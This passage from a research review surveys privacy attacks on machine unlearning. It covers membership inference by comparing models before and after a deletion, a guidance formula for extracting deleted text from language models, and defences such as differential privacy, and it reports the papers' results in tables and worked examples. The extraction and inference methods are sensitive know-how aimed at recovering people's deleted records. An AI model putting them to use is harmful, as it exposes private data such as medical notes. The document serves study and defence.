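| D | Never in the data | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |

Three of the four gains are positive, so the Degradation Count is 0.75. The gains add up to 0.60, so the Degradation Rate is 0.15. If both attacks guessed at random, the count would still be about 0.5, so only a count well above 0.5 is informative. In the experiments on tables of records rather than images, the highest count was 0.94 and the highest rate was 0.40.

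### Why models that generalise well lose most

The AUCs vary widely between models. Adult contains US census records, from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each record in Insta-NY is a place in New York, and the model predicts the type of place from its check-in times. The gap in the table is accuracy on training data minus accuracy on new data, in percentage points.

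| Data and model | Gap | Ordinary attack (AUC) | Two-version attack (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Insta-NY, small neural network | 25.5 | 0.553 | 0.619 |
| MNIST, image network | 0.3 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
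| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |

The biggest gains came on models where an ordinary attack, which uses only one version of the model, failed. Such an attack has to separate the effect of training on a record from how easy the record is to classify. Comparing the versions before and after the deletion removes this difficulty, because the record is equally easy both times. A model that generalises well responds to its training records almost as it does to new ones, so the effect of training is small, but the observer can still see it if nothing else has changed.

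In a decision tree, the change can be very small. The tree sorts people into groups and gives everyone in a group the same probability of being a high earner, which is the share of high earners among the group's training records. Suppose one group contains 500 training records, 400 of them high earners, so its probability is 0.8. If the developer deletes one high earner and the tree keeps its shape, the probability becomes 399/499, or about 0.7996, and the other groups' probabilities don't change. The observer can then rule out everyone in the other groups. But someone in the same group who was never in the data would look just like the deleted person, so the attack still makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that deletions also change the shape of the tree, which would make them easier to detect.

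*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* attributes the attack's near-chance result on MNIST to the network's low overfitting. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Adult decision tree also had a small gap between training and test accuracy and was easy to attack. Two other things probably matter. First, a deletion is hard to detect if the record had little effect on the model, as with one handwritten 7 among hundreds. Second, random differences between two training runs of a neural network can hide the effect of one deletion. This noise would explain why the small networks were hard to attack even on Insta-NY, where the accuracy gap was large. DenseNet on CIFAR-10 is noisy too, but it had memorised its training images so thoroughly (94% accuracy on them and 48% on new ones) that a deletion was still detectable.

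### Deletions that hide one another

All these results assume that the observer compares the versions immediately before and after a single deletion. If he instead queried the model in January and again in March, other people's deletions may also have changed it in between, making it harder to attribute a change to one record. The attack's AUC against logistic regression on Insta-NY stayed at 0.84 or above with fewer than ten versions in between, and fell further as the number grew.

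Deleting records together has a similar effect. The AUC fell from 0.972 with one deletion to 0.842 when the developer deleted 10 of the 5,000 records (0.2%) at once. Batching therefore gives some protection here too, but people who request deletion have to wait longer.

SISA also weakened the attack. Chen and colleagues used five shards and averaged the probabilities from the five models. If the one retrained model's confidence drops by 0.15 and the other four stay the same, the average drops by only 0.03.

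Neither kind of protection is reliable. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the developer deletes 2% of the training data at once, which affects every shard. The attack sorts records into three groups (retained, deleted and never used), so a random guess is right a third of the time. For a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on TinyImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes, the attack sorted 95.6% of records correctly after deletion with SISA and 92.5% after full retraining. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 82.3% and 80.0%.

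The same study found that its attack improved as the developer deleted more records, from 0.1% of the data up to 40%, whereas Chen and colleagues saw the opposite. The models may explain part of the difference. In a deep network, noise from retraining already hides small changes, so further deletions do little extra harm to the attack. The network also becomes much less confident about a memorised image once that image is deleted. Larger deletions may also give the observer more examples to train on.

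### What a developer can withhold

Chen and colleagues tested four defences. The AUCs below are for logistic regression on Insta-NY, with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) as the attack classifier.

| Defence | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Publish only the highest probability | 0.947 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.635 |
| Publish only the label | 0.546 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.519 |
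| Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 | 0.477 |

Publishing only the highest probability barely weakens the attack, because the observer can estimate the others. If a model with nine classes assigns 0.60 to the top class, the observer can divide the remaining 0.40 equally among the other eight and run the attack as before.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes its predictions look less certain. The large drop to 0.635 may overstate the protection, because scaling removes no information if the developer publishes the probabilities at full precision. For example, with two classes and a constant of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and anyone who knows the constant can square the new odds to recover the original ones.

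Differential privacy reduced the attack to guessing at both settings. The formal guarantee is strong for ε = 0.7 but very weak for ε = 4.64. Since e^4.64 is about 104, the guarantee would still hold if a test found every deleted record while wrongly flagging 1% of people who were never in the data. The 0.519 result therefore shows that this attack failed, but a better one might succeed.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage*, applying it with ε = 5 to a small CIFAR-10 network reduced the accuracy of the three-way attack from 62.9% to 34.6%, close to guessing, but the network's accuracy on new images fell from 68.0% to 49.8%. The paper favours dropout, which discourages memorising by switching off a random part of the network during each training step. A dropout rate of 95% in the last layers reduced the attack's accuracy to 43.9%, and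 accuracy on new images fell only to 63.2%. However, dropout offers no guarantee, and the attack still did clearly better than guessing.

### Are labels alone safe?

Publishing only the label does not reduce accuracy, and it lowered the AUC almost to chance because removing one record rarely changes the class a model predicts. However, the AUC of 0.546 is for an observer who sends the record once to each version. Chen and colleagues pointed out that an observer can recover much of the missing confidence information by sampling, which means sending many slightly altered copies of a record and counting how often the label changes. If 95 of 100 altered copies keep their label before a deletion and 70 keep it afterwards, the model's confidence has fallen.

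Lu and colleagues published a label-only attack on unlearned models in 2022. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites it, along with the attack by Chen and colleagues, as evidence that labels as well as probabilities can reveal deleted records. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible.

Even one query to each version of an overfitted model can be informative. The label-only attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage* checks only whether each version labelled the record correctly. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it assigned 53.3% of records to the correct group out of the three.

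A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. The network labelled all its training images correctly and 68% of new ones. An observer can call an image "never used" if the original model got it wrong, "deleted" if only the later model got it wrong, and "retained" if both got it right. If the later model does as well on deleted images as on new ones, this rule correctly identifies all the retained images, 32% of the deleted ones and 32% of those never used, for an average of about 55%. On CINIC-10, a larger set of small photographs, the same calculation gives 63%. The study reports 62.5% in one place and 69.2% in another for what appears to be the same setting. The lower figure is more plausible because it is close to the calculated one.

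This rule would fail against the Insta-NY logistic regression, which labelled only 51% of its own training records correctly. Labels therefore offer less protection for models that have memorised more of their training data.

### Training against the attacker

Liu and colleagues try to build the defence into unlearning itself. The developer trains an attack classifier of the kind that Chen and colleagues describe, then adjusts the unlearned model in two alternating steps until the attack can no longer classify the deleted records. The unlearning step moves the model's answers towards those of a small model trained on 20% of the retained data, while keeping the unlearned model accurate on the retained records. The privacy step changes the parameters so that the attack's probability for each deleted record moves towards 0.5. The researchers describe this as a game in which the unlearning step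 leads and the privacy step responds.

The privacy score is the distance between the attack's output and 0.5, so 0 is best and 0.5 is worst. On Adult, the score was about 0.5 after retraining and below 0.1 with the paper's method. On three image datasets, the method's score was about 0.2, still lower than after retraining. Deleting 1% of CIFAR-10 with the method took 54 seconds, compared with 2,034 seconds for retraining, and accuracy was about one percentage point lower than the retrained model's.

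However, the method protects the model only against an attack the developer already has. Liu and colleagues didn't test other attacks that compare the two versions of the model. Their privacy theorem assumes that the attack's average output is 0.5, which the method is supposed to achieve, so the theorem gives no separate guarantee.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary membership inference attack on the unlearned model alone. After retraining, the attack classified the deleted records as members 48% to 62% of the time, about the rate expected for records the model has never used. With the game-theoretic method, the rate was 0% to 4%. Retraining is the standard, so a rate this far below it looks like over-forgetting, though the researchers take it as a sign of more thorough removal. If the attack gives ordinary results for other records not used in training, an unusually confident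 "not a member" result would mark a record as deleted. The paper gives no rate for those other records, so it isn't clear whether this would work.

### The records that stay

Cohen and colleagues proved that a deletion can expose people who didn't request it, but the first evidence of this in ordinary classifiers was weak. Chen and colleagues deleted one record from models trained on Insta-NY and tried to distinguish retained records from ones that were never in the training data. Having the models from both before and after the deletion helped a little, but the AUC stayed below 0.6 for all four kinds of model.

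*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger results with larger deletions and deep networks. The attacker is a user who requests deletions and queries the model before and after, perhaps under the pretext of checking that the developer complied. He has 5% of the training data deleted, and the developer retrains the model.

The attack relies on the model's confidence changing less for retained records than for others. A network that has memorised an image might give its label a confidence of 0.99 both before and after the deletion. For an image it has never used, the confidence might go from 0.70 to 0.45, or from 0.45 to 0.70. A large change in either direction is therefore a sign that the model never used the record, and a stable confidence suggests that the record was retained.

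To turn the change in confidence in the correct label, d, into a decision, the attacker first converts it to log((1 + d)/(1 − d)), which can take any value, not only those between −1 and 1. He uses shadow models to estimate two bell curves, one for retained records and one for records never used. He then checks which curve makes the observed change more likely, so he doesn't need an attack classifier.

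Xue and colleagues tested 500 retained and 500 unused images at a time and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. Random guessing gives 0.5. The single-version results use the same method, but with one model's confidence instead of the change in confidence.

| Data and model | Original model only | Retrained model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 0.822 | 0.833 | 0.914 |
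| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.822 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.821 |

The later model alone reveals only slightly more than the original, and most of the extra risk comes from comparing the two. The new attack also did better at this task than the attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, which were designed to find deleted records.

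It is less clear that the deletion itself explains the attack's success. Retraining a deep network on exactly the same data would also shift its answers on unfamiliar images more than on memorised ones, so any routine update might help this attacker. In one experiment, ResNet18's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.3% to 67.1% after it lost only 5% of its training data, so something besides the missing data may also have changed. But on SVHN, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point and the attack still reached 0.82, so the attack doesn't depend on a large drop in accuracy.

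The requirement to delete 5% is a more practical limit. Few users own that much of a training set, although a large data supplier or a group acting together might. The attack still worked well at 2.5%, the smallest share reported.

The attack was weaker after approximate unlearning than after retraining. Xue and colleagues attribute this to approximate methods disturbing the retained records, which makes the model's answers on those records less stable. Differential privacy stopped the attack, whose balanced accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.53, but the models' accuracy on new images fell by 33% to 43%, and Xue and colleagues doubt that such models would be usable.

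### Telling three groups apart

An attacker who knows only that a record's confidence stayed the same can't tell a retained record from an unfamiliar one that happened not to change. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage* solves this by using the sum of the two confidences as well as the difference. The following numbers are invented:

| Record | Before | After | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
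| Deleted | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| Never used | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

The difference separates the deleted record from the retained record and the one the model never used, and the sum separates those two from each other. In real data the sums for deleted and unused records often overlap, so the attack needs both numbers. A small neural network learns the boundaries between the three kinds of record from shadow models.

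Against ResNet-18 with full retraining, the attack was right for 92.5% of records on TinyImageNet, 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and 59.3% on CINIC-10. An adapted version of Chen and colleagues' attack reached 86.4%, 62.1% and 51.1%. On text, the new attack was right for 73.7% of records against a small language model trained to classify film reviews by sentiment, and for 64.1% against one trained to sort news posts by topic.

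The study's main claim is that deletion makes retained records easier to identify. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary membership inference attack identified 82.0% of the retained images as members when it used the original model and 92.7% when it used the retrained one. The three-way attack, which used both models, identified 95.7%. These rates are hard to interpret on their own, because an attack that labeled every image as retained would score 100%.

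A fairer comparison fixes the false-alarm rate. When at most 5% of the other images may be wrongly classed as retained, the three-way attack finds 44.3% of the retained images on CIFAR-100, 12.7% on CINIC-10 and nearly all of them on TinyImageNet. In these experiments, the risk to people whose data stay in a model therefore ranges from modest to almost total, depending on the dataset.

### What an average hides

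Low AUCs also need caution, because a few deleted records can still be fully exposed. Suppose a developer deletes 100 records, and 10 of them are so unusual that the model's confidence on them drops more than on any record outside the data. The other 90 look like unused records. The AUC is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which seems close to harmless, although an observer can identify 10 people with certainty. By the same calculation, the 0.511 on MNIST could mean that about 2% of the records are fully exposed, or it could be noise. Chen and colleagues report averages, which don't distinguish the two.

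*Revisiting Privacy Leakage* varied which records the developer deleted. When the developer deleted outliers, the attack's F1 score, which combines how many deleted records it finds with how often the records it flags were deleted, was 98% on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. When the developer deleted typical records, the score was 46% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CINIC-10. This fits the idea from Feldman's memorisation score that unusual records affect a model most.

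The finding needs checking, though, because two selections of images that should largely overlap gave opposite results. The study counts an image as an outlier if the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes. It also tested images with high uncertainty, which by its formula are nearly the same images, but their score on CIFAR-10 was only 30%. The experiments suggest that exposure varies greatly between records, but they don't show which records are most at risk.

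Averages can also make an attack look more useful than it is. With full retraining on CIFAR-100, the three-way attack found 69% of deleted images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, an observer who screened 10,000 people, 10 of whom had their records deleted, would correctly flag about 7 people and wrongly flag about 500. Such an attack is a poor way to search for unknown people whose records were deleted, but it gives real evidence about someone the observer already suspects, such as a former patient known to have complained to the hospital.

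*Revisiting Privacy Leakage* builds on a 2022 finding by Carlini and colleagues that removing the training records most vulnerable to membership inference made other, previously safe records vulnerable. They called this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer exposes the next.

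## Experiments on language models before and after a deletion

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) showed in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* that anyone who compares a language model before and after an update can recover sentences added to or removed from its training data.

Most attacks on classifiers let an observer answer a yes-or-no question about a record they already have. A language model writes text, so an observer who knows only how a deleted record begins can try to make the model finish it. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this attack against exact unlearning in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, which first circulated as *Breaking the Gold Standard* and appeared at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

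### Scoring the next word with two models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The observer feeds the known opening to both versions and compares their probabilities. He needs either the weights (the model's parameters) of both versions or, if the developer only sells access, token probabilities he saved from the original model.

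Training on a text raises the probability of its words, so a word that has become much less likely since the deletion probably came from the forget set. Wu and colleagues give each candidate word the score

new × (old / new)^w,

where "old" and "new" are its probabilities under the original and the retrained model. The constant w, the guidance scale, sets how much the change counts. At w = 1 the score is simply the old probability. At w = 2 it is the old probability squared, divided by the new one.

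Suppose a deleted medical record began "Mrs Hale, born 4 May 1961, suffers from", and the next word could be only one of three. The last column shows the scores rescaled to add up to 1.

| Next word | Old probability | New probability | Old² / new | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lupus | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| diabetes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| asthma | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

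Either model alone would have written "diabetes". Only the comparison points to lupus, which lost five sixths of its probability after the deletion.

The formula comes from treating the original model as the retrained model plus some extra training on the forget set. That training moves each probability part of the way from the retrained model's value towards q, the word's probability in the forget set itself:

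old ∝ new^(1−λ) × q^λ.

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling", and λ runs from 0 (the extra training had no effect) to 1 (the model matches the forget set completely). Solving for q gives the score above, with w = 1/λ. Using a scale of 2 therefore means assuming that training moved the model halfway. A model that memorised the texts more thoroughly needs a smaller scale, because its probabilities are closer to q.

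Wu and colleagues used a scale of 2 for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and 1.4 for Llama2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. (At 1.4, lupus still ranks first in the example, with about 0.50.) These values did well when the researchers tested several on news articles by comparing the output with the deleted text, which a real observer can't do. But the same values worked on other data, so precise tuning doesn't seem essential.

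Dividing by the new probability can also give an absurd word a high score. If the original model gave such a word a probability of one in a million and the retrained model gave it one in ten trillion, its score would be 10, far above the 1.8 for lupus. The attack therefore ignores any word whose probability in the original model was less than a hundred-thousandth of the top word's. In the example the cut-off is four in a million, which excludes the absurd word.

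### How much text the attack recovers

The main experiments used two unlearning benchmarks, MUSE and TOFU. From MUSE, Wu and colleagues used the BBC news articles from after August 2023. TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on a whole dataset to make the original model. For exact unlearning, they started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it without a randomly chosen 10% of the data. The observer knew the first half of each deleted news sentence, or the question in TOFU, and had to produce the second half or the answer. An extraction counted as exact if the output contained every word of the true continuation in the right order.

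| Data and model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.224 |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 0.013 | 0.384 | 0.438 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.133 |

An observer could extract some of the deleted texts using the original model alone, but almost none using the retrained model alone. For Phi-1.5 on MUSE, using both models more than doubled the share extracted with the original alone. For Llama2-7B on the same articles, the original alone yielded a much larger share, and using both models added only about 5 percentage points.

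The number of epochs (passes over the training data) has a similar effect. With more epochs, the original model reproduces more of the text by itself, so the comparison adds less. The comparison therefore helps the attack most when the model has memorised its data moderately. Wu and colleagues consider this the usual case, since training for too long makes a model perform badly on new text.

The size of the forget set made little difference. Deleting data in batches gives some protection in linear regression but is unlikely to help here, because the known opening singles out one text at a time.

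The attack also worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. On TOFU, exact extraction rose from 0.055 to 0.108 for Phi-1.5 and from 0.018 to 0.055 for Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger model. Leakage also rose in a test on text released with the WMDP benchmark, though the text used was general biology, not hazardous knowledge.

A stronger attack on the original model alone didn't close the gap. ETHICIST learns an artificial prompt that draws out memorised text. It extracted 7.3% of the deleted TOFU texts from Phi-1.5, compared with 7.0% for ordinary generation, even though the observer had half the retained data to train it on. Combining ETHICIST with the two-version comparison raised the share to 15.3%.

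### Invented patients

To test a more sensitive case, Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,000 notes about invented patients. Each note starts with the patient's name, date of birth and visit date, followed by the symptoms, examination, diagnosis and treatment plan. They then deleted 100 of the notes and retrained the model without them. An observer who knew only details such as the name and dates could recover 14 of the 100 deleted notes exactly using the original model alone, and 21 using the original and retrained models together. The retrained model alone produced none of them, so the notes weren't easy to guess from their standard format.

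The models trained on these notes for 11 epochs, compared with two or three in the main experiments, so the original model had more opportunity to memorise them. The observer also gets 79 notes that contain errors, and the attack gives him no way to identify the 21 correct ones. On average, his output contained about 46% of the true note's words in the right order, compared with 32% from the original model alone.

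### Approximate unlearning and defences

The comparison helps less after approximate unlearning. The table below shows Wu and colleagues' results for Phi-1.5 on TOFU, where the original model alone gave 0.070. The last column measures how closely the later model's answers match the retained data.

| How the developer removed the texts | Exact extraction with both versions | Match on retained data |
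|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.120 | 0.567 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 0.090 | 0.516 |
| NPO | 0.080 | 0.282 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.073 | 0.240 |

NPO and plain gradient ascent damaged the model badly, so many words lost probability for reasons unrelated to the forget set, which made the attack less reliable. The approximate method that damaged the model least also leaked the most.

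Approximate methods aren't necessarily safer, though, because the unlearned model may still hold the text. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an attack recovered 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes using only an unlearned model's token probabilities. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the text of a model's replies to recover the prompts it had learned to refuse.

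A developer can also compare the two versions as a check before release. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) measure how much information about the forget set is shared between the two versions' internal representations. They treat this shared information as knowledge that unlearning failed to remove, and find that it correlates with vulnerability to known reconstruction attacks.

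Wu and colleagues tried to protect the retrained model in two ways. They first added unrelated text during retraining, but even adding ten times as much text as the forget set contained lowered extraction only slightly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had also found that changing other, non-sensitive data in the same update was an unreliable defence. Wu and colleagues then added random noise to each training step. Enough noise reduced the attack's success to roughly that of an attack on the original model alone, but the new model then performed hardly better on the retained data than the pretrained model had before any fine-tuning. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues saw more promise in returning only some of a model's predictions, which works for a hosted service but not for published weights.

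### Detecting a deleted text from a single score

An observer who can't see token probabilities may still be able to tell whether the developer deleted a given text. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small open language models, Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b, as classifiers. In one task, the model read a synthetic online comment and predicted whether its author was young or old. In the strictest test, the observer sent a comment to the versions of the model from before and after the deletion and received one score from each, based on the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The observer flagged the comment as deleted if the two scores differed by more than a threshold.

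The table gives results for Pythia-1.4b with 64 comments tested. Each figure is the average number of comments the observer identified correctly while making one mistake.

| Score | Retraining | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 4.55 | 14.25 | 10.55 |
| Cross-entropy, −log p | 27.55 | 4.70 | 5.85 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 4.45 | 18.20 | 21.75 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more vulnerable than approximate unlearning in this setting, but the table supports this only for the cross-entropy score. Retraining exposed the fewest comments with the other two scores.

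The scores differ because each scales the same change in probability differently. Suppose p falls from 0.99 to 0.90 for one comment and from 0.20 to 0.11 for another. Both falls are 0.09, but cross-entropy rises by 0.10 for the first comment and 0.60 for the second, while the log-odds fall by 2.4 and 0.7. An observer who receives any of the three scores can calculate the other two and use whichever works best. If he knows which one that is, he correctly identifies the most comments after retraining, 27.55 compared with 21.75 after NPO. If he chooses badly, he finds only four or five. He also has to estimate the right threshold, because he can't tell when he has made exactly one mistake without the true answers.

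In a second test, the observer knew the models' architecture and had their raw outputs and similar data of his own. This let him train shadow models with and without each text he cared about. The attack identified more than 18% of the texts at a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, so the evidence of deletion would be strong for some people.

With the weights of both versions, Du and colleagues could also reconstruct deleted texts without being given any of their words. The observer starts with random numbers that stand in for a text and calculates how the developer's unlearning method would change the original model to make it forget them. He then adjusts the numbers until the calculated change points in the same direction as the real one. This resembles the reconstruction of records from linear models, but uses a search instead of an exact solution. When the developer used gradient ascent to remove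 one of 1,000 training texts, the attack recovered 81% of its words from Pythia-1.4b and 44% from OPT-1.3b. After NPO, the figures were 70% and 32%. Du and colleagues tested this attack only on approximate methods, and the observer has to know which one the developer used.

After approximate unlearning, an observer can sometimes identify the removed texts without the original model. Du and colleagues gave some texts the wrong label, like the cat labelled as a chair in the first section. After gradient ascent on OPT-1.3b, a test using only the unlearned model still detected 17% of these texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An earlier version of the test, which used ordinary texts, detected less than 2%.

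### From fine-tuned models to larger ones

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the deleted texts made up a tenth of a small fine-tuning set, and the model went over that set several times. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own notes works under much the same conditions, but one person's emails would be a tiny share of the training text for a large general-purpose model. Both versions of the model in the experiments also started from the same pretrained weights and trained only briefly, so they differed in little besides the forget set. Chance differences between two complete training runs of a large model could hide the effect of a single deletion.

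Some evidence suggests that smaller changes can leak too. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added, about 0.1% more text. Starting from the single word "Turkey", their search comparing the two versions returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second most likely phrase. The phrase occurs six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the updated model alone didn't rank it among the top 10,000. A deletion gives an observer the same two versions in the opposite order, first with the messages and then without them. This search also required knowing far less than half of each sentence, though the phrase was repeated and the model was tiny by current standards.

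It is less clear whether the observer needs a deletion at all. Llama2-7B came out before the MUSE articles were written, so the public pretrained model was not trained on them either. An observer might therefore use it in place of the retrained model as soon as the fine-tuned model is available. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warned of this risk to organisations that fine-tune public models on private data. The retrained model should be a better comparison, because its training data differs from the original's only by the forget set. But if its advantage is small, most of the extra leakage was possible before anyone asked for deletion. Wu and colleagues leave the use of public models to future work.

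### Old versions that nobody can recall

A defender of exact unlearning can reply that its guarantee covers only the final model, and that the guarantee held. The retrained Phi-1.5 reproduced just 0.4% of the deleted news texts. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues claim extra leakage only in settings where the models from before and after the deletion are both exposed.

The reply is right about the definition, but someone who asks for deletion cares about who can read her data afterwards. In the MUSE test with Phi-1.5, an observer who first sees the model after the deletion can extract 0.4% of the deleted texts, instead of 10.1%. An observer who kept a copy of the original model could already extract 10.1% and can now extract 22.4%. So whether deletion helps her depends on who kept a copy and what they would do with it.

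A company that runs its model as a hosted service can switch off the original. An outsider then has only the probabilities he saved, which may not cover the continuations he needs. In the Mrs Hale example, the original model gave "diabetes" a higher probability than "lupus", so he may have saved its predictions for what follows "diabetes" but not for what follows "lupus". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who saved too little beforehand can't use their method.

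Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Users often keep earlier versions for purposes such as fine-tuning. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that old versions can also remain in use when models run on people's phones, because some users are slow to install updates and others may have copied the old model. The old copies still hold the deleted record, and releasing an updated model makes the record easier to extract from them. If the developer releases no update, everyone who downloads the model in future gets the record too.

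Protection against people who keep old copies therefore has to start before the first release. The developer can leave sensitive records out of the training data or train the original model with differential privacy. Wu and colleagues added their noise only during retraining, when the observer already had the original model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that differential privacy weakened their attack, but training took much more computation and the resulting models were less useful.

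## Experiments with the unlearned model alone

An observer who has only the unlearned model can't detect a deleted record after exact unlearning, but approximate methods can over-forget it, leaving the model worse on that record than a retrained model would be. Suppose a hospital's model usually gives the correct diagnosis a probability of around 0.80 for patients it never trained on, but only 0.15 for one patient with ordinary symptoms. The model should do better than that even if it had never trained on her record, so the observer can suspect that the developer deleted it. This test requires her record, whereas some classifiers can recognise unlearned language models from their general behaviour.

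### The Streisand effect

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used the term "Streisand effect" for unlearning that makes a deleted record more noticeable. The term refers to the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to have a photograph of her house taken off a website, and the publicity led many more people to look at it. Golatkar et al. argued that a developer should compare the unlearned model with a retrained one rather than just try to make it fail on the forget set.

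The researchers deleted 100 images of one class from a small image classifier. A model retrained without those images mislabelled only 15.3% of them in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, since it had learned from other images of the same class. One crude unlearning method, which removes the class from the output layer, raised both figures to 100%. A model that had merely never seen those 100 images would not mislabel all of them, even though the usual intuition would count this result as perfect forgetting.

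Another method trained the model further with random labels on the deleted images. Golatkar and colleagues then measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the classes. For the deleted images, the measurements clustered at the level of pure guessing, whereas a retrained model makes confident predictions for some unfamiliar images and uncertain ones for others. Despite this over-forgetting, the model relearned the deleted images quickly when given them again, which shows that it still held information about them.

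### Why an AUC of 0.1 is as bad as 0.9

A membership test that ranks records by the model's confidence should do no better than chance on deleted records (an AUC of 0.5). If the unlearned model is still too confident about them, the AUC might be 0.9. If unlearning went too far and left the model less confident about them than about unused records, it might be 0.1. An AUC of 0.1 reveals as much as 0.9, even though it looks safer. It means that a deleted record ranks above an unused one in only one pair out of ten, so an observer who ranks by low confidence instead puts the deleted record first in the other nine.

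The attacker has to know whether to rank records from highest confidence or from lowest. If he knows which unlearning method the developer used, he can run it on his own model and see whether confidence on the deleted records ends up too high or too low.

### Over- and under-forgetting in MUSE

The MUSE benchmark scores errors in both directions. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, compare the forget set with held-out texts that the model never used, and define privacy leakage as

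(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

The membership test looks at the least likely words in each text, because a model gives few words a low probability in a text it has memorised. In MUSE, a lower AUC indicates stronger memorisation, the reverse of the usual convention. On news articles, the AUC was close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained model, and it approaches 1 with over-forgetting. The score is the relative difference from the retrained model's AUC, so an AUC of 0.97 would score (0.97 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +106%. Negative scores indicate under-forgetting, and Lee and colleagues accept any score within 5% of zero.

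Eight unlearning methods were tested on Llama2-7B after it was fine-tuned on BBC news. The last two columns of the table show word overlap with the true text or answer, out of 100.

| Model | Privacy leakage (%) | Reproduces deleted articles | Answers questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
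| Gradient ascent + training on retained data | 108.1 | 4.9 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + staying close to the original | −96.1 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + training on retained data | 105.8 | 1.2 | 40.5 |
| NPO + staying close to the original | −95.8 | 26.9 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | −99.8 | 57.2 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 109.6 | 19.7 | 28.3 |

Task vectors train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set more thoroughly, then subtract the resulting change in parameters from the original. "Who's Harry Potter", the method that Eldan and Russinovich developed, also trains such a copy but uses it to adjust the probability of each word as the model writes. (The paper labels its news result as under-forgetting, but by the paper's own formula a positive score means over-forgetting.)

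Only plain gradient ascent came close to zero, and it did so because it destroyed the model. A model that produces nothing useful responds the same way to deleted and unused articles, so the membership test can't separate them.

Among the methods that left a working model, whether the model forgot too much or too little depended on how the developer protected the retained data. NPO with further training on the retained articles over-forgot almost as much as the measure allows. When NPO instead used a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on those articles, the deleted articles remained nearly as exposed as before, even though the model reproduced less than half as much of their text.

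Checking what a model writes can miss over-forgetting. The model unlearned with Who's Harry Potter reproduced the deleted articles about as much as the retrained model did (19.7 compared with 20.8), yet it had the worst over-forgetting score.

### Comparing answers with a retrained model's

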